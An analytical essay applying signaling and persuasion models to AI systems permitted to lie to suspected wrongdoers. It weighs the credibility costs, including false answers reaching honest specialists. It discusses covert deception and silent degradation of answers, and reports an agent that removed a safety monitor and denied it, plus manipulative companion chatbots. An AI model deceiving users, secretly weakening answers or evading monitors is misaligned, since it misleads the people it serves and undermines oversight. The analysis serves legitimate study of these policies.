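# Credibility of AI answers when users know deception is sometimes permitted

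## What conditional deception is and why users' beliefs matter

Conditional deception is a policy under which an AI system deceives people only in certain conditions, which its developer may state or keep hidden. The usual motive is safety. An AI that answers questions about chemistry, biology or computer security will sometimes get them from someone who plans harm, and a false answer might stop that person, whereas a refusal would only send them elsewhere. But everyone else can learn of the policy too, and once they know that some answers are deliberately false, they have to decide how much to believe the answers they get.

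Suppose a chemist asks an AI how long a toxic compound stays active in water, because she wants to know when she can safely empty a tank of contaminated rinse water. A would-be poisoner asks the same question in the same words, because he wants to know whether the compound would last in somebody's water jug. The true answer is six days, but the AI is allowed to tell anyone it suspects that the answer is six hours. If the poisoner believes the false answer, he gives up on the compound, but if the chemist believes it, she empties the tank more than five days too early.

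The *trigger* is the condition that switches the deception on. Here it is a suspicion about the user. It could also be a topic, in which case everyone who asks about the compound gets the false figure. A *false positive* is an honest user or a harmless request that sets off the trigger, such as the chemist who reads "six hours".

The case for lying to the poisoner is that he would learn from a refusal that the AI has noticed him, and he could then reword the question or try another source. A lie wastes his time and may end the plan. But it works only if he believes it, and he can read about the policy as easily as the chemist can. So the developer needs the AI's answers to stay believable for the deception to work, apart from anything it owes to honest users.

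### Lies, weak answers, refusals and mistakes

The chemist may not get the right figure for several reasons. The AI may have the right figure but tell her six hours instead, which is an ordinary lie. It may use *silent degradation*, deliberately giving her weaker help without telling her, such as a vague paragraph about temperature and sunlight or a reply from a less capable model under the same name. It may give an *open refusal*, either by declining to answer or by switching to a weaker model and telling her so. Or it may get the chemistry wrong by mistake.

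After an open refusal, a user knows that the AI has declined to answer, and she can call a colleague or check a handbook. If the AI instead gives a false answer such as "six hours", she can't tell from the answer whether it is a lie or a mistake. A vague answer is also ambiguous, because the AI may be withholding information or may have nothing better to offer. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of execution errors, meaning accidents (OpenAI, 2025). An AI could give the same wrong dosage on purpose to a patient it suspected of planning a poisoning, and the patient couldn't tell from the number that it was deliberate.

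Knowing the reason behind the text would settle the matter, but the chemist has no access to it. OpenAI explained in the same document that users may not know about the instructions a model has received from OpenAI or from the company whose app they are using. Some models also work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought, which users see in summary at most. She could test the water herself, but she asked so that she wouldn't have to.

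Some answers fall between the categories. For certain harmful requests, OpenAI's 2025 rules called for either refusal or "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as safety allows. If the AI gives the chemist general disposal advice and tells her it has left out the details, the answer is close to an open refusal. If it doesn't tell her, the answer is silent degradation.

### The game between the AI and its users

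Economists and game theorists call the party that knows something and sends a message about it the *sender*, and the party that has to act on the message the *receiver*. When the AI answers the question about the compound, it is the sender and the chemist is the receiver. Each user also has a *type*, a private fact about them that matters to the other party. Here, the type is whether the user is honest, like the chemist, or dishonest, like the poisoner. The AI has to guess the type from what the user writes and does.

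Suppose the chemist adds that she works in a university laboratory. This claim takes almost no effort to make and the AI cannot check it, so it is *cheap talk*. The poisoner can make the same claim and has good reason to. The AI's reply is also cheap talk, because the AI can write "six days" as easily as "six hours" and the chemist cannot check either figure when she receives it.

A *signaling model* is a game in which one side's choice of message or action may reveal what it privately knows. Suppose the developer offers verified accounts to people whose laboratory will vouch for them. The chemist can get one in an afternoon, while the poisoner would have to forge papers or find an accomplice. If she signs up and he does not, the types are *separating*, meaning that they behave differently, so the AI can treat them differently. If both only type the sentence about the university, they are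 *pooling*, and the AI cannot tell them apart. Pooling can also describe how the AI treats them, as when it gives both the false figure as a precaution.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and the beliefs match how people actually behave. Suppose the chemist verifies, the poisoner does not, and the AI tells the truth only to verified accounts. This can be an equilibrium as long as verification costs the chemist less than the correct figure is worth to her, and costs the poisoner more than it is worth to him. If forged papers become cheap enough, it is no longer an equilibrium, because the poisoner also gains by getting a verified account.

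The worst possibility is *babbling*, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. If the chemist thinks the AI's figures are noise, she ignores them. The AI then gains nothing by choosing them carefully, so her belief turns out to be right. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but people do not necessarily end up in it, and a company that sells answers has strong reasons to avoid it.

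### What a small rate of lying costs

*Credibility*, in what follows, is the probability that a well-informed user should give to an answer being correct. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when it is sincere. The developer then lets it lie in 2% of cases, which the chemist cannot pick out, and every lie is wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are lies. Of the 980 sincere ones, 931 are right and 49 are mistaken. So credibility falls from 95% to about 93%:

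P(correct) = 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

That looks like a small price. The picture changes if the chemist tests the water and finds that the answer was wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the AI lied to her:

P(lie | wrong) = P(wrong | lie) × P(lie) / P(wrong) = 1 × 0.02 / 0.069 ≈ 0.29

Of the thousand answers, 69 are wrong, and 20 of those are lies. When she finds that an answer is wrong, her suspicion that it was a lie rises from 2% to 29%, even if it was an innocent mistake. Counting errors would not help her much. To tell an error rate of 6.9% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards, she would need to check around 900 answers, and her questions would have to trigger deception as often as other people's do.

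Whether a drop of two points matters depends on what she stands to lose. Her *reliance threshold* is the credibility below which acting on an answer is not worth the risk. If she gains G by acting on a right answer and loses L by acting on a wrong one, she should act only when credibility is above L / (L + G). With a loss nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, and she goes on using the AI as before. With a loss sixteen times the gain, the threshold is just over 94%, so a drop from 95% to 93% means she should no longer act on the answer.

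The 2% is also an average, and the lies may not be spread evenly across questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern toxic compounds and all 20 lies are among the answers to them. Credibility is then 76% for those questions, which include the ones the chemist asks in daily work, and still 95% for the other 900. Someone asking about a tax form loses nothing, provided they know that the lies are confined to toxic compounds and believe what the developer has told them about this.

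### What developers have published, and what they do

A user who wants to estimate how often an AI lies can start with its developer's rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how Claude should behave and is used in training. Its rule on lying is close to absolute, in that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This includes telling white lies and creating false impressions with technically true statements. Claude may withhold information that could endanger third parties, and it need not always explain why it declines a request, but it should not give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. Under these rules, the AI may refuse to answer the chemist, but it may not tell her six hours or pass off a deliberately vague paragraph as its best effort.

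Honesty is nonetheless not among the constitution's "hard constraints", the short list of things Claude must never do, such as giving meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic announced the document, it argued that bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but that people can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. The chemist would want a rule about lying to make a model's actions predictable and testable. A near-absolute rule mostly does this, though she still has to guess what the exceptions might be.

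OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented it as a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Answering "six hours" while knowing it to be false would plainly violate it. Silent degradation probably would too, since the model would be hiding something it does.

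It is less clear how firmly the rule binds. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, from root rules, which nobody can override, down through system, developer and user level to guidelines. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule, which developers and users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A rule that can be overridden gives limited reassurance to a chemist who uses the model through another company's app and cannot see that company's instructions. The February 2025 version did include the safeguard that the model should not covertly act against a user's interest, for instance by planting errors in code, even if a developer instructs it to.

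OpenAI told its models in the 2025 Model Spec to be explicit when they cannot fulfil an instruction, with an exception for privileged information. It also promised users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the models' behaviour. That promise is among the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the 2026 text. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gave a broader reason for publishing its rules, arguing for AI that more people can understand and help shape. The 2025 version said that the public text might not include every detail but was fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intended. That reservation could cover an unpublished trigger for open refusals, but it is hard to see how it could cover unpublished permission to lie to suspects.

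Microsoft's rules are still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document, released in September 2026, that focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027, so it is not a reason to believe or doubt an AI's answers today.

Published rules are also only evidence of how a model behaves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) examines whether outsiders can efficiently check that models follow their developers' published rules. The chemist should base her estimate on the model's behaviour where she has evidence of it,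 and on the rulebook where she does not.

In practice, models routinely refuse requests openly. At least one deployed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, has used silent degradation, and its hidden limits became a public issue in June 2026. Giving false answers to suspected wrongdoers is still only a proposal, and Anthropic's published rules exclude it. Models also sometimes deceive people without any such policy. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An episode like that gives users a reason to believe models less, but it isn't conditional deception, because no developer authorised the denial.

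How much less do users believe an AI once they learn that it may deceive some of them? If the AI's limits are clearly stated, such as a promise to lie only about toxic compounds, do users lose trust only in answers within those limits? And does the chemist become as distrustful as the poisoner, or can the AI deceive the poisoner while the chemist continues, with good reason, to believe its answers?

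## Models of a single answer from a source known to lie sometimes

The earlier fall in credibility from 95% to 93% is one case of a general formula. Call the AI's accuracy when it is sincere *a*, and call the share of answers to questions like hers that the chemist takes to be lies *q*. If every lie is wrong, an answer is right only when the AI was sincere and made no mistake:

credibility = a(1 − q)

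For a well-informed user, q is the true lying rate. A user who has misread the policy will use a different value and act on it.

As before, her reliance threshold *t* is L / (G + L), where L is her loss from a wrong answer and G is her gain from a right one. She keeps relying on the AI as long as she thinks its lying rate is at most 1 − t/a, where *a* is the share of its sincere answers that are right. For an AI that is right 95% of the time when sincere, the limits are as follows.

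| Loss from a wrong answer, compared with the gain from a right one | Reliance threshold | Highest lying rate the user tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 47% |
| 3 times | 75% | 21% |
| 9 times | 90% | 5% |
| 16 times | 94% | 1% |
| 19 times | 95% | 0% |

A user choosing a varnish for a garden bench can tolerate a lot of lying, but one emptying a tank of toxic rinse water can tolerate very little. With an AI that is 95% accurate when honest, if her loss from a wrong answer is more than nineteen times her gain from a right one, she shouldn't act on even an honest answer without checking it. Users can tolerate more lying from a more accurate AI. At 99% accuracy, a user who must be 90% sure before acting can tolerate lying in 9% of cases instead of 5%.

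In this model, belief falls smoothly, by slightly less than one percentage point for each percentage point of lying, but behaviour changes abruptly. A chemist who needs 90% credibility to act on an answer will act when the lying rate is 5%, because credibility is still just above 90%, and will stop at 6%, when it is just above 89%. A developer who tracked only how often she used the AI would see no effect until she stopped using it.

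She would have been losing out well before that. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth −9. An answer from an honest AI is then worth 0.50 to her on average. At a lying rate of 2% it is worth 0.31, and at 5% it is worth 0.025. At the 2% rate, credibility has dropped by only about two points and she still uses the AI exactly as before, but the answer has lost 38% of its value. Across many users with different thresholds, total use would decline more gradually, and the people with the most to lose from a wrong answer would stop first.

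Silently weakening answers reduces credibility less than lying does, because a weakened answer is sometimes right. If weakened answers are right with probability d, credibility becomes a(1 − q) + dq, where q is now the share of answers that are weakened. If d is 60%, the user with a 90% threshold tolerates weakening in up to 14% of cases.

On a yes-or-no question, a source that always gives the opposite of what it has found is as informative as an honest one, because a listener who knows this can reverse the answer. This doesn't help the chemist, because knowing that "six hours" is false leaves every other figure possible.

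### A source that leans the same way with everyone

The formula takes the lying rate as given, while game theorists ask where it comes from. Their best-known model of cheap talk, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), concerns an adviser with a constant bias, who wants the receiver to do something somewhat different from what the receiver would prefer.

Their standard example applies to the chemist. Suppose a compound may stay active for anything from zero to ten days, with every length equally likely. The chemist wants to wait exactly that long. An over-cautious developer wants everyone to wait one day longer, and has trained the AI accordingly. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual wait and the wait it wanted. If the ten days are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the developer's one-day bias is 0.1.

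The AI therefore cannot credibly report exact figures. If the chemist took them at face value, the AI would report seven days for a six-day compound. If she learned to subtract a day, the AI would gain by adding two. But it can credibly tell her whether the compound lasts less or more than three days. She then waits until the middle of the stated range, which is a day and a half or six and a half days.

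She can believe this because the AI gains nothing by lying. If a compound lasts exactly three days, the developer wants her to wait four. Her two possible waits, 1.5 and 6.5 days, are both two and a half days away from four, so the AI does equally well with either statement. It does better with "less than three" if the compound lasts less than three days, and with "more than three" if it lasts longer. A cut at the midpoint, five days, would fail because her possible waits would then be 2.5 and 7.5 days. If a compound lasted 4.9 days, the developer would want her to wait 5.9, which is closer to 7.5 than to 2.5, so the AI would exaggerate.

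The two-range message still reduces her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 2.9 days to 1.8. Her suspicion also leaves the developer worse off. The developer would rather she knew the exact truth and always waited one day less than it wanted than have her guess from two broad ranges. That outcome isn't possible, because the AI would start to inflate exact figures once she believed them.

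Crawford and Sobel proved that the equilibrium always takes this form, with the sender reporting in effect only which interval the truth lies in. The largest possible number of intervals is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)

where b is the bias on the 0-to-1 scale. A bias of one day gives two intervals, half a day gives three, and a tenth of a day gives seven. At two and a half days or more there is only one interval, which is babbling. At the far end, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put every equilibrium on a par with babbling. An AI that openly knew it was talking to the poisoner would be close to that position.

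A policy of lying to a few suspects affects the chemist differently from a constant slant. Under a constant slant, every answer is off in a direction she knows, so she allows for it, but every user gets vaguer answers. Under conditional deception, the developer wants her to have the exact figure, and the AI usually gives it to her. The rare lie may be wrong by more than five days, and she can't correct for it, only decide whether to take the risk. Crawford and Sobel's result therefore poorly predicts what happens when an AI lies to suspected poisoners. It would apply to a developer who wanted all users to think chemicals are a bit more dangerous than they are.

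Rare lies can also have a known direction. If the AI lies only to deter poisoners, its lies will always understate how long a compound lasts. The chemist can then take "six days" as sincere and be suspicious only of "six hours".

### How much lying a known rule can carry

One-sided lying of this kind has a well-studied limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely.

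Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better still with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 reports are true, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts all 60. It makes sense for her to convict even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

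This prosecutor never lies. The law requires him to report whatever the investigation finds, and he can choose only what to subpoena and which tests to run. But the arithmetic is the same for a source that commits to a published rule of giving false reports in three out of seven innocent cases, so the example is relevant to an AI whose developer announces when it will lie.

The judge gains nothing from the reports. If she ignores them and acquits everybody, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows them, she convicts 30 people correctly and acquits 40 correctly, which is also 70. An honest investigation would have made her right every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed why the totals match. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" report, the prosecutor could add a few more false ones and she would still convict.

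The same calculation works for other thresholds. If the listener needs a probability t before she acts, and the prior probability is p, the rule can give false reports in at most this share of the cases where the claim is untrue:

p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

A judge who thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only if guilt were at least 90% likely. The prosecutor could then report at most about 5% of innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge would convict 33% of all defendants.

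A known rule also cannot shift what people believe on average. In the example, the judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so her average belief in guilt is 30%, the same as where she started. Likewise, lies the chemist has allowed for cannot make her underestimate persistence on average across all the compounds she asks about, though they can still make her badly wrong about one of them.

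The prosecutor's best rule is also fragile. If the judge thought he reported 31 of the 70 innocent defendants as guilty instead of 30, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" report would fall just below 50%, and she would acquit all 100. A developer with any doubt about its users' thresholds would have to keep deception well below the limit. It has less reason than the prosecutor to approach the limit, since it wants the chemist to get the right answer and gains nothing when she gets a wrong one.

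### What lying costs the liar

The prosecutor's success depends on the law that makes him report the result. Without it he would say "guilty" every time, the judge would stop listening, and he would get no convictions. Most real sources fall between these two cases. They can lie, but they face some penalty or burden if they do, such as a fine, a lost customer, the work of faking records, or a bad conscience.

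Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost rises the further the sender's claim is from the truth. In Kartik's equilibria, the sender still exaggerates nearly all the time, and the listener discounts its claims.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of an AI with a one-day bias, misstating a figure is as bad for the developer as an equally large error in the chemist's waiting time. Under Kartik's formulas, the AI then claims seven days for a compound that lasts six. The chemist knows the pattern and waits six. The AI can't unilaterally stop exaggerating, because she would take a report of six to mean about five. Near the top of the scale, it can't exaggerate by the full amount, so it reports ten days for every compound that lasts longer than about 8.6. Below that point she learns the exact truth, which is far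 better than the two broad ranges she got when lying carried no penalty.

Even a small lying cost can make claims informative when they otherwise would not be. In the same example, with a bias of three days, claims convey no information until the lying cost exceeds one-twentieth of the one above. As the cost grows very large, claims approach the plain truth.

All this assumes that people know the figures run high. A newcomer who takes "seven days" literally waits a day too long, as the over-cautious developer wanted. Kartik also considers listeners like this, who believe every claim. They restrain the sender much as a penalty for lying would, because an exaggeration large enough to sway the sceptics would move the believers further than the sender wants.

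Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, measure the cost of deception by its effect on the receiver's beliefs. If Alice, standing outdoors at midday, tells Bob it is midnight, she has lied, but the lie has no deception cost because Bob's beliefs don't change. A sender incurs a cost only when its message produces a different belief from the one its expected message would have produced. Raising the cost from zero to a very high level moves the model from pure cheap talk, where the sender has no commitment, to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the sender is fully committed and never departs from its rule.

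The table below applies the model to the prosecutor, who values a conviction at 1. The cost is the amount subtracted from his payoff if he moves the judge from being certain of innocence to being certain of guilt. Where several equilibria are equally good for him, the table uses the one that is best for the judge.

| Cost of deception | Innocent defendants reported guilty, out of 70 | Convictions, out of 100 | Correct verdicts, out of 100 |
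|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge ignores the reports | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 45 | 85 |
| 2 or more | 30 | 60 | 70 |

At a penalty of 1, a false "guilty" would win the prosecutor a conviction worth 1 but lose him 1, so he may as well be honest. At a penalty of 2, the judge is only 50% sure after a "guilty" report. An extra false report moves her belief half as far, so he again loses 1. The 30 false reports she already expects carry no penalty because they don't distort her beliefs. In this sense, users who know an AI's lying rate and allow for it aren't deceived about the policy, though some of them still get a false answer and act on it.

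The judge does best when the prosecutor is partly, but not fully, bound to his reporting rule. A prosecutor who cannot break his rule can build in as many false reports as the judge will tolerate. If he might break it, the rule has to be more truthful for her to believe him at all.

It would be a mistake to conclude that users should want developers to have trouble keeping their word. Eilat and Neeman also describe cases in which the sender would like to reveal everything, and there weaker commitment hurts both sides, because the sender has to be vaguer than it wants to be. In the Crawford and Sobel setting, a deception cost works like a cut in the bias, with b − α/2 taking the place of b, where α is the cost. With a bias of 0.1, a cost of 0.1 is enough for three intervals instead of two, and a cost of 0.2 makes the whole truth believable. The chemist and the developer mostly want the same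 thing, so their situation is probably closer to this one than to the courtroom. (Whether she has reason to think the developer keeps to its rule is a separate problem.)

### A chatbot that exaggerates need

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) applies the prosecutor's logic to emotional-support chatbots. In its model, the chatbot can tell whether a user is in a bad emotional state and needs support, or is fine. The user can't tell, and wants to continue the conversation only if the need is real. The chatbot's payoff rises whenever the user continues.

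The motive is realistic enough. According to the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that many companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with emotionally manipulative tactics. These tactics sometimes increased use after the goodbye by as much as 14-fold. This is evidence of an incentive to keep users, but it doesn't show whether the apps misreport anyone's emotional state.

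The chatbot's best strategy is to tell every user who needs support that they need it, and to tell some users who are fine the same thing. The formula for the prosecutor's false reports also gives the share of fine users the chatbot misleads, where p is now the chance that a user needs support and the user's threshold for continuing replaces the judge's threshold. If 30% of users need support and the threshold is 50%, the chatbot misleads 43% of those who are fine. It misleads 29% at a threshold of 60%, and 5% at a threshold of 90%. Across these three thresholds, the share of all users who continue falls from 60% to 50% to 33%.

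So the chatbot lies less often to more sceptical users, meaning those who need stronger evidence before they carry on talking. These users would stop talking to it if it lied to them as often as it lies to less sceptical users.

Pahuja and colleagues also conclude that the lying does not reduce the user's payoff, but this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that provides no information. They put a truthful chatbot in the same category as a silent one, although a truthful chatbot would let the people who need support find out and stay. With the 30% and 50% figures, the user's average payoff in the model is 0.35 with either the lying chatbot or a silent one, and 0.50 with an honest one. The user therefore gets 30% less than an honest chatbot would have provided, while the chatbot's owner keeps the engagement.

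In an extension of the model, users have some sense of their own state. If that sense is right 80% of the time, the rate at which the chatbot misleads people who are fine falls from 43% to 11%, because someone who feels fine is harder to convince. The chemist's training protects her in a similar way, since it would make her question "six hours" for a compound when related compounds last for days.

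This protection holds only if the chatbot has to keep sceptical users talking. Pahuja and colleagues assume that it must convince even the users who feel fine, and with these numbers that keeps 37.5% of all users talking. But the chatbot could instead tell everyone that they need support, lose the users who feel fine, and keep the 38% who already feel bad. That is slightly better for the chatbot, and its messages would then carry no information.

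### What users would have to know

All of these models assume that the listener knows a lot. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge sees how the prosecutor set up the investigation. In Kartik's model, the listener knows everything about the game except the fact the sender is reporting. Users of the support chatbot know how often it misleads people who are fine, though not whether it is misleading them now. Listeners in all of these models apply Bayes' rule without error. Each model also ends after a single answer, so it leaves out users who later check a figure and return angry.

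Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also assumes that the sender, a prosecutor, knows how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption, so the prosecutor sees only the court's conviction rate, 40%. If the judge has been convicting whenever guilt was at least as likely as innocence, that rate is consistent with any share of guilty defendants from 20% to 70%. A prosecutor who guessed 30% when the truth was 20% would design an investigation that reports too many innocent defendants as guilty. The judge, who knows the true figure, would be only 37% sure of guilt after each "guilty" report and would acquit everybody. A developer could make the same mistake about how often its users' questions are harmless, or about how much users stand to lose.

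The assumption that matters most for the chemist is that she knows the lying rate. Suppose the developer announces that the AI lies in 2% of cases like hers, and she thinks this is probably true but sees one chance in five that the real rate is 30%. For a single answer, only her average estimate counts:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076

She should therefore act as if the AI lied 7.6% of the time, which puts credibility at about 88%. If her threshold is 90%, she stops relying on the AI, although she would have relied on it at the announced rate of 2%. Cutting the announced rate to zero would raise credibility only to about 89%, because most of the lying she fears is unannounced.

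## Models in which the AI cannot tell honest users from bad actors

An AI that lies to users it suspects of being bad actors will lie to actual bad actors at one rate and to honest users, whom it suspects by mistake, at another. The AI has to guess which group a user belongs to, although users know this about themselves.

Let *t* be the share of bad actors' requests that set off the trigger, and *f* the share of honest users' requests that do. (Here *t* is a catch rate, not a reliance threshold.) If every flagged request gets a false answer, the credibility formula splits in two:

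credibility for an honest user = a(1 − f)

credibility for a bad actor = a(1 − t)

Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time when sincere receives 10,000 questions, 100 of them from bad actors. It flags 90% of the bad actors' questions and 1% of the honest ones, and gives false answers to those it flags. An honest user should then give an answer a 94% chance of being right, down from 95%, while a bad actor should give it 9.5%. The two would be equally distrustful only if the AI flagged both groups' questions at the same rate, which happens when the trigger is purely a topic or when the AI's suspicions are no better than chance.

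The policy looks much worse when judged by who receives the lies. The AI tells 90 lies to bad actors and 99 to honest users, so 52% of its lies reach people the policy is not meant to deceive. Honest users are so numerous that a 1% error rate among them produces more lies than a 90% detection rate among bad actors. If only one question in 1,000 came from a bad actor, honest users would receive 92% of the lies. The chemist can reasonably keep trusting the AI under this policy, but a regulator counting the honest users it deceives could reasonably object.

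If the chemist discovers that an answer was wrong, there is a 17% chance that it was a lie, so an innocent mistake is still more likely. For the poisoner, the chance is 99%. He can therefore infer that the AI has noticed him, as he could from a refusal, but only after he has checked the answer.

### Honest specialists

The 1% false-positive rate is an average, and the AI will suspect some honest users more than others. Suppose specialists such as the chemist send 5% of the honest questions, and the AI flags 10% of those questions because they are often about toxic compounds. These specialists then receive about half of the 99 lies. Everyone else faces a false-positive rate of about 0.5% and has little reason to worry.

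For the specialists, credibility is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A specialist who needs 90% before she acts therefore stops relying on the answers. The poisoner, for whom credibility is 9.5%, has stopped too, so they both respond to the AI in the same way even though their beliefs are far apart. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *partial pooling* for a sender whose messages differ from case to case but not enough for the receiver to tell the cases apart. The specialist cannot tell them apart because a false "six hours" looks exactly like a true one.

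Some real values of t and f are available for refusals, but not for lies. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of AI models on 542 biology prompts written by PhD-level experts. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts when they come from the general public and answer the rest, which are harmless or close to the boundary. The last column below shows what credibility would have been for an honest biologist asking the prompts that should be answered, if each refusal had been a false answer and 95% of the other answers had been accurate.

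| Model and date in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts refused | Credibility if refusals had been lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 43% | 54% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 1–3% | 92–94% |

The experts chose many of these prompts because they were borderline, so a biologist's ordinary questions would probably trigger the safeguards less often. Even so, a false-positive rate that is only annoying when the AI refuses would make its answers useless if it lied instead.

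A developer that wants a higher t usually has to accept a higher f. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new, stronger classifier (a small AI system that flags risky requests) also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. But better classifiers can lower f with little loss of t. Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless prompts fell by about 20 points in a week, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely moved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an August update, Claude Fable 5 handed users over to a weaker model on about 85% fewer biology questions. A cut of that size would lower the specialist's 10% to 1.5% and raise credibility to nearly 94%, enough for her to use the answers again.

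### Lying to someone who knows the policy

The poisoner knows his own plans, and if he has read about the policy, he also knows that the AI flags nine in ten people like him. Suppose he asks whether the compound lasts longer than a day in water, with no idea beforehand which answer is more likely. If the AI tells flagged users the opposite of the truth, he can assume the reverse of whatever it tells him and be right 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% if the AI were completely honest. An AI that lied to the poisoner only 47% of the time would serve the developer far better, because its answers would be right half the time and he would learn nothing from them.

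A developer would more likely have the AI lie in one direction, telling every suspected poisoner that the compound breaks down quickly. Suppose the AI makes no innocent mistakes, and poisoners ask about 100 compounds that last and 100 that don't. They get a true "no, it doesn't last" for all 100 short-lived compounds and a false one for 90 of the others. After a "no", a poisoner should still see a 47% chance that the compound lasts, compared with 50% before he asked. He has learned almost nothing from the answer, and he can't get the truth by reversing it.

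Lying to poisoners more often can therefore make the lie less believable. Suppose a poisoner asks whether a compound lasts, and goes ahead if he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that it does. Suppose also that the compound lasts in 100 of 200 cases, and that the AI truthfully says "no" in the 100 where it doesn't. For "no" to deter him, the AI can lie in at most 66 of the cases where the compound lasts, and must tell the truth in the other 34. If it lies in 90, the compound lasts in 47% of the cases where the AI says "no", so he goes ahead. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" faces the same limit when trying to persuade a judge.

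When two sides want exactly opposite things, the standard prediction is babbling. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) starts from a simplified version of the D-Day landings, in which the Allies can send the Germans a costless message about where they will attack. In the usual equilibrium, the Germans ignore the message.

Since real deceivers do fool people, Crawford adds players who follow simple rules. Some receivers believe whatever they hear, and others assume it is a lie and believe the opposite. A sophisticated sender cannot truly fool a sophisticated receiver in equilibrium, so it sends the message that fools whichever of these two groups is more common. When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, lying brings no gain, and everyone does as well as they would without messages.

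Lying to poisoners is then a bet that they will believe the answer. If 60 out of 100 flagged poisoners believe a false yes-or-no answer and 40 assume the opposite, the lie misleads 60 and gives 40 the truth. If the AI had refused to answer, none of them would have learned anything about the compound.

A poisoner who understands all this can still believe the lie if he thinks the AI probably hasn't flagged him. Suppose he gives a convincing cover story and puts the chance of a flag at 5%. After a "no", he should put the chance that the compound lasts below 5%, and he gives up. The policy works on poisoners who have never heard of it and on those who overestimate how well they are disguised. A developer would therefore like chemists to know f and poisoners to underestimate t, and it could publish f but not t.

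### Decoys, and the cost of checking

Network defenders deceive intruders with *honeypots*, machines that look ordinary but are meant to waste an attacker's effort and let the defender watch. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models this as a signaling game. The defender knows which machines are decoys and describes each one, truthfully or not, as "normal" or "honeypot". The attacker reads the description and either attacks or withdraws. He wants to hit normal machines and avoid decoys, and the defender wants the reverse.

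No separating equilibrium exists, because an attacker who could trust the defender's descriptions would use them to avoid every decoy. Except in a borderline case, in any equilibrium where neither side randomises, the attacker ignores what the defender says and decides based on the share of decoys. In Pawlick and Zhu's numerical example, he attacks every machine when 40% are decoys and none when 41% are. The defender's payoff jumps at this threshold, although the attacker's changes smoothly.

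False answers could work in the same way on a bad actor who knows about them. He can't work out the right instructions by reversing false ones, as he could with a yes-or-no lie. If each attempt costs him money and risks exposure, a 9.5% chance that the instructions are right may not justify trying them. He can be deterred without believing any particular lie, as long as he knows that lies are common.

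The comparison has one serious gap, which is that the only receiver in Pawlick and Zhu's game is the attacker, so a decoy never deceives an honest user. An AI may get the same question from a chemist and a poisoner and be unable to tell them apart, so any false recipe intended for the poisoner may be given to the chemist by mistake.

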